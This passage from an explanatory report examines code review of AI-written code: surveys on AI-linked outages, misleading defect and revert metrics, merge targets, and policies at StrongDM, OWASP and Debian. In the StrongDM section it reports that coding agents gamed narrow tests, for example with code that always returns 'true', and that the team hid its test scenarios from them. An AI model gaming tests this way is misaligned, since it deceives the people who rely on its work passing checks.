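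The 90-day reset would have ended in June if it ran to schedule. If outages fell during the reset, that would be only weak evidence that review prevents them, because extra approvals also slow releases, so there are fewer changes that could cause an outage.

### Have four in five organisations had outages from AI code?

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American or British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% said that AI coding tools had been linked to at least one production incident or service outage at their organisation in the previous six months.

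That is Stokel-Walker's description of the finding, and he doesn't reproduce the question. As he describes it, the finding covers more than outages from AI code. An incident can be much smaller than an outage, and it can be linked to an AI tool without involving AI-written code, so Amazon's wiki incident would count.

The figure also doesn't show that AI-written code is riskier than other code. Suppose a large company has 16 production incidents in six months, and AI tools play a part in one-tenth of its changes, which are exactly as safe as the rest. The chance that at least one incident involves AI is

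$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

So 81% of such companies would answer yes even if AI had caused no additional incidents. A better survey would ask companies how many incidents they had and what share of their changes involved AI.

In another Undo finding, more relevant to review, the leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. That is a worrying number, but it is an estimate by managers, and Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure for code that people wrote.

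New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, published a similar study in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that a large majority of the American technology companies in its survey had a production failure tied to AI code in the previous six months. Most teams said they often ship such code without checking it line by line. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. These teams may still review the code in other ways, and many may never have read human-written code line by line either.

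According to the study, AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical problems in live systems as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". If much of the AI code wasn't carefully reviewed, the gap could come from the missing review, the AI, or both. Comparing reviewed AI code with reviewed human code would help separate the two causes.

Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Undo benefits if managers believe that AI code is hard to debug, and New Relic benefits if they believe that faults appear only once software is running. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many engineering leaders have seen AI-related failures, but neither article compares companies that have AI mandates or merge targets with companies that don't.

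### Why short-term figures can miss hidden defects

Thin review can let more defects through without any rise in the usual measures.

When defects take months to appear, growing output can hide a decline in quality. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, and 2% contain a defect that appears six months later. It sees 20 defects a month. Reviewers then become less careful, and the share of new changes with a defect rises to 3%. Over the next six months, output doubles to 2,000 changes a month. The company now sees 30 defects, which come from the first 1,000 less carefully reviewed changes. A manager who divides 30 by the current 2,000 merges gets 1.5%, down from 2%, and concludes that quality has improved.

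Dividing the 30 defects by the 1,000 changes from the month that produced them gives the correct rate, 3%. But to do this, the company has to trace each defect to the change that caused it and wait six months before judging any month's work.

**Dilution.** A defect rate can also fall because a company adds many safe changes, such as corrections to documentation. In this invented example, ordinary changes become twice as likely to contain a defect:

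| | Changes before | Defects before | Changes after | Defects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |
| Very simple changes | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 3,000 | 50 (1.7%) |

The overall defect rate falls even though customers encounter two and a half times as many defects. A company can avoid misreading the rate by comparing similar changes and by reporting the number of defects as well.

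Developers often have good reasons to repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. Reverting the discount-code fix would make "BLACK FRIDAY" work again, but would bring back the original error for customers who type a space at the end. A new change that removes only the spaces at the end would be more sensible. Later work may also depend on the faulty change, in which case a revert would break that work.

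The slight fall in the revert share at the company that He and colleagues studied is weak evidence against a moderate rise in defects, because agents have made new fixes quick to write and developers may now revert a smaller share of the defects they find. If developers used to revert half of 40 defects and now revert a third of 60, the number of reverts stays at 20. Reverts can also overstate defects, since a team that can easily generate a replacement may revert working code that it merely dislikes.

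Revert counts can miss serious incidents too. Engineers can't restore a deleted environment by undoing a merged change, so a failure like the one in December wouldn't necessarily add to the count. A revert count also gives a misspelled label the same weight as a fault that stops millions of orders.

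## Which changes to targets and staffing would protect checking?

Managers decide what the company counts, what it rewards and how much time people have for review. In 2026, several companies changed what they count, mostly by dropping contests over token use. News reports of these decisions don't include review or defect figures from before and after, so most of the evidence about what helps is developers' opinions.

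### What developers find helpful

Newman and colleagues showed developers 14 remedies for problems with code review and asked which ones they had used or seen used, and which two helped most. About 640 people answered. The table gives some of the results.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
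| Authors explain the purpose of a change and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for example with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Management measures code quality and makes it a priority | 24% | 10% |

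Newman and colleagues caution that a remedy people find helpful may not measurably improve review. The respondents had all recently commented on code, so they may favour remedies that shift work to authors. The 11% for more people or hours doesn't mean that time is unimportant, since each respondent could choose only two remedies and fewer than a third had seen this one tried.

Self-review came first, but a merge target can take away the time it needs. In the earlier invented example, an author who had to merge 32 changes a week couldn't check any of them thoroughly. Such an author may tick the self-review box without reviewing the code, or let an agent do the review and never read the result. One engineering manager asks everyone on his team to run an AI review before submitting a change, then reruns it to see whether they did. He can catch authors who skipped the tool, but not those who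 ran it without looking at their code.

### Counting review as well as output

He et al. advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth alongside throughput. A team then gains less by merging changes that nobody read, because its coverage falls as its output rises. Coverage should exclude reviews by the developer who asked an agent for the change. Otherwise a company could reach 100% by having developers approve their own agents' work.

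Reviewers can game these targets too. They can raise coverage in a minute by approving a change without comment, and raise depth by remarking on spelling. AI makes this easier. Of the 996 people whom Newman and colleagues asked how they use AI for review, 23% had it post comments automatically and 13% posted its comments themselves without changing them. If these AI-written comments appear under the reviewer's name, the company will record them as a substantive human review.

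Newman and colleagues warn that targets for review time, lines of code or numbers of pull requests can reward the wrong behaviour, and that AI makes such figures trivial to game. A company with a long queue may be tempted to set a target for review time. Newman and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and suggest tracking how many people are familiar with each part of the code.

Audits are harder to game. Suppose an experienced engineer reviews 20 randomly chosen merged changes from scratch each month, and one month finds serious faults in four that colleagues had approved. The manager learns what reviewers are missing, which coverage doesn't measure. But with only 20 changes, the true share with serious faults could be from about 6% to 44%, so a manager shouldn't use one month's audit to rank teams.

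### Credit for reviewing

Newman and colleagues recommend that companies make review work visible and cite it in performance evaluations, which would help engineers who review a lot but merge little. One interviewee thought reviews would go faster with "an actual organizational push". Another thought that submitting code without understanding it would be less of a problem if people regularly reviewed each other's code.

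If managers only count reviews, people will do more of them and spend less time on each. A manager could instead read three or four of a person's reviews before an appraisal and ask the people who wrote the code which comments led them to change it. Colleagues might still agree to praise each other, and a manager who doesn't know the code has to rely on someone who does. The survey is weak evidence for giving credit in appraisals, because the 16% who favoured encouragement from management were endorsing something broader.

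Under the multitask model, a simpler option for a company that can't judge review well is to weaken the reward for merging. Managers could still use the merge count to plan work but leave it out of appraisals and rankings. Developers would have to believe this, though, and they may not if their manager still brings up the count every month.

### Charging defects to the author's team

In the invented example, each escaped defect took 20 hours of staff time, but its author spent only 5 of them. A thorough check took the author 0.75 hours and saved them 0.6, so an author who thought only of their own hours would skip it. If the author's team had to do all the repairs and answer all the complaints, the same check would save the team 2.4 hours, and the team would have as much reason to check as the company does. An author with a personal merge target could still leave the repairs to teammates,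 so the target would also have to be set for the team instead of for each author.

Teams could avoid the charge by blaming a fault on another team's code, calling a defect a feature request, or refusing work on old code where faults are likely. They might also report fewer problems, which would be dangerous because the company needs to hear about them early. A defect that takes a long time to appear may escape the charge if the team has broken up by the time a customer tries "BLACK FRIDAY".

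None of the 14 remedies in the survey involves charging defects back. The closest is measuring code quality, which only 10% of respondents put in their top two. The case for charging defects back therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic, so a company would do well to try it with a few teams first.

### Planning review time with output

He and colleagues argue that companies should plan reviewers' capacity as carefully as authors'. This may reduce output less than managers expect. The seven engineers in the staffing example each open 8 changes a week but have time to review only 6. If a change takes its author two hours and a careful review takes one, each engineer spends 22 hours a week writing and reviewing changes.

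If the team splits those hours so that it reviews everything it writes, each engineer opens and reviews about 7.3 changes a week (22 / 3). Output falls by about 8%, and the share of changes that get a careful review rises from 75% to 100%. Each engineer still produces about 1.8 times as much as before AI, but a company that insists on doubling output would need more reviewers.

If a manager sets aside seven hours a week for review but still ranks people by merges, developers have a reason to spend those hours writing code. Some evidence suggests that reviewers value the time when they get it. Newman and colleagues also asked how people manage their attention, and setting aside more time for review tied for first with being selective about what to examine within a change.

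One Google team has tried to limit when people review. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes developers who approved a constant stream of small requests by reflex, which she calls "approval fatigue". The team introduced quiet hours to keep requests out of evenings and weekends. It also lets reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which saves colleagues in other time zones a 12-hour wait. The discount-code change would have met that condition. Boonstra reports no measurements of whether people now read more carefully.

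### Dropping usage metrics

If managers don't measure AI usage, a developer can fix the stray-space bug by hand without looking like a slow adopter. Reviewers may also see fewer unnecessary changes. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating firm Moody's: "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI."

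Companies retreated from token contests mainly to save money, not to protect review. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that AT&T joined Meta and Uber in capping employees' AI use. Amazon, however, closed its employee-built leaderboard, KiroRank, over concerns that it led people to inflate their AI use, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

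Amazon's teams can still measure how much their members use AI, so the pressure to use it may continue without a public ranking. If a merge target remains, dropping the usage metric still leaves developers with a reason to generate code that someone else has to review.

### Deciding in advance what can merge without a human

Late in the study, some changes at the company He and colleagues studied began going through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. Otherwise, reviewers make that choice one change at a time, often when they are behind on their own work.

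*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that reviews and merges lower-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. It has handled hundreds of thousands of changes, and developers reverted them a third as often as other changes. This comparison makes the system look better than it is, because low-risk changes would need fewer reverts even if the automated review did nothing. Meta also raised the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile and saw no loss of safety, which is somewhat better evidence. But the researchers left measuring the rate of escaped defects to future work.

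A rule based on size would let the discount-code change through, since it is a single line. A better rule would be based on what the code does, and would require human review of any change that affects what customers pay. Defra, the British government's environment department, has similar guidance for its developers. It treats human review of AI-generated code as essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical parts.

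Developers with a merge target have a reason to make their changes look low-risk, for example by splitting them into smaller ones. The people who decide what counts as low-risk should therefore not have a merge target.

### The case against human review

If automated review catches as much as people do, less human review is a saving. An AI team at StrongDM, which makes security software, takes this view to an extreme. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, lists the team's rules, which include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". He also suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, so he combines a ban on human review with a usage metric.

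McCarthy admits that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents took shortcuts such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. The team now relies on what it calls scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase to keep them from the agents. The team estimates what share of the software's attempts at these scenarios would satisfy the user. It also built copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

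This could catch more faults than a tired reviewer. It would catch the discount-code bug if someone thought to include a scenario that used an old code with a space in it. McCarthy gives no defect figures, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable its software is.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes the opposite position in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. The cheat sheet requires a developer to approve every AI-generated change before it merges, to show that they have reviewed and understood it, and does not accept AI approval as a substitute. It also warns that tests give no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. StrongDM's separate scenarios partly address this last problem.

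Changes to targets and staffing don't settle who is responsible when something fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior". OWASP wants every AI-generated change to have a human owner. A company with a merge target could easily name an owner who never reads the code, which would give it someone to blame without preventing any defects.

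Developers of Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, voted on AI use in August 2026. They rejected a ban and left disclosure of AI help voluntary, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* identifies the winning option as "Responsible Use of Generative AI".

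The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it. This protects the contributor's own check but doesn't require anyone else to review the change. The resolution is therefore less strict than Newman and colleagues suggest when they describe Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests.

### How good is automated review?

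Many developers like using AI for review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. However, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. An AI reviewer can miss most faults and still improve a review. If a person would catch five of ten faults and the AI points out two more, the review is better, but the AI alone would produce a worse review than the person alone.

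AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume. Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used it more had less difficulty keeping up. Those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it. Automated comments also need someone to act on them, and 45% of respondents said code authors fail to engage with these comments at least half the time.

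*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated review of agent-written pull requests in open source. Among pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision, developers merged 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on, and 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers and other automated tools had commented on.

The researchers then examined the 98 changes that had only automated comments and were closed without being merged. In 60.2% of them, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. They conclude that review agents should assist people rather than replace them, and recommend using the agents for narrow checks.

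Chowdhury and colleagues' results are weak evidence about what automated review misses. A lower merge rate could mean that the AI reviewers correctly stopped bad code, or that people ignored changes they never intended to use. A keyword search can overlook a useful comment, such as "this also removes the space in BLACK FRIDAY". They also didn't examine the comments on merged changes, so they can't tell whether noisy comments made a merge less likely. Their data come from the same 2025 collection that Duma and colleagues used, and AI reviewers have probably improved since.

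### What a company would need to measure

A company can start by testing an AI reviewer on past pull requests that caused known defects in its software, using the code as it stood at the time. It could mix in harmless pull requests to count false alarms. This would show which kinds of fault the AI reviewer catches. It wouldn't be a fair comparison with human reviewers, because the test would leave out the faults they caught before those faults could cause failures.

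A randomised trial would be fairer. The company could send half of its eligible changes to an AI reviewer alone and the other half to the same AI reviewer and a person, then trace later defects back to each group. If the true defect rates are 3% without the person and 2% with one, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 merges a month, the trial would take nearly eight months, plus the time defects take to appear. Block, which makes about 10,000 production changes a week, could collect enough in a week.

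The company would also have to know how much time the average defect takes up. With those rates, people prevent one defect for every 100 changes they review. If a careful review takes an hour, human review saves time only when the average defect takes up more than 100 hours. A failure at the checkout of a large shop could easily take up that much time, while a misspelled label would not. Whether human review saves time may therefore differ between parts of the same company's code, and StrongDM's approach could suit some of them.

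Reviewers in the trial need enough time to review properly. If they are rushing to meet their own merge targets, human review may appear to add little because the targets have made it ineffective.

Defect counts would still not measure what people learn from reading each other's code. The company could measure some of this by asking someone other than the author to repair a fault and timing the repair. If those repairs become slower where people have stopped reviewing, the company is losing some of the time it saved by skipping review.
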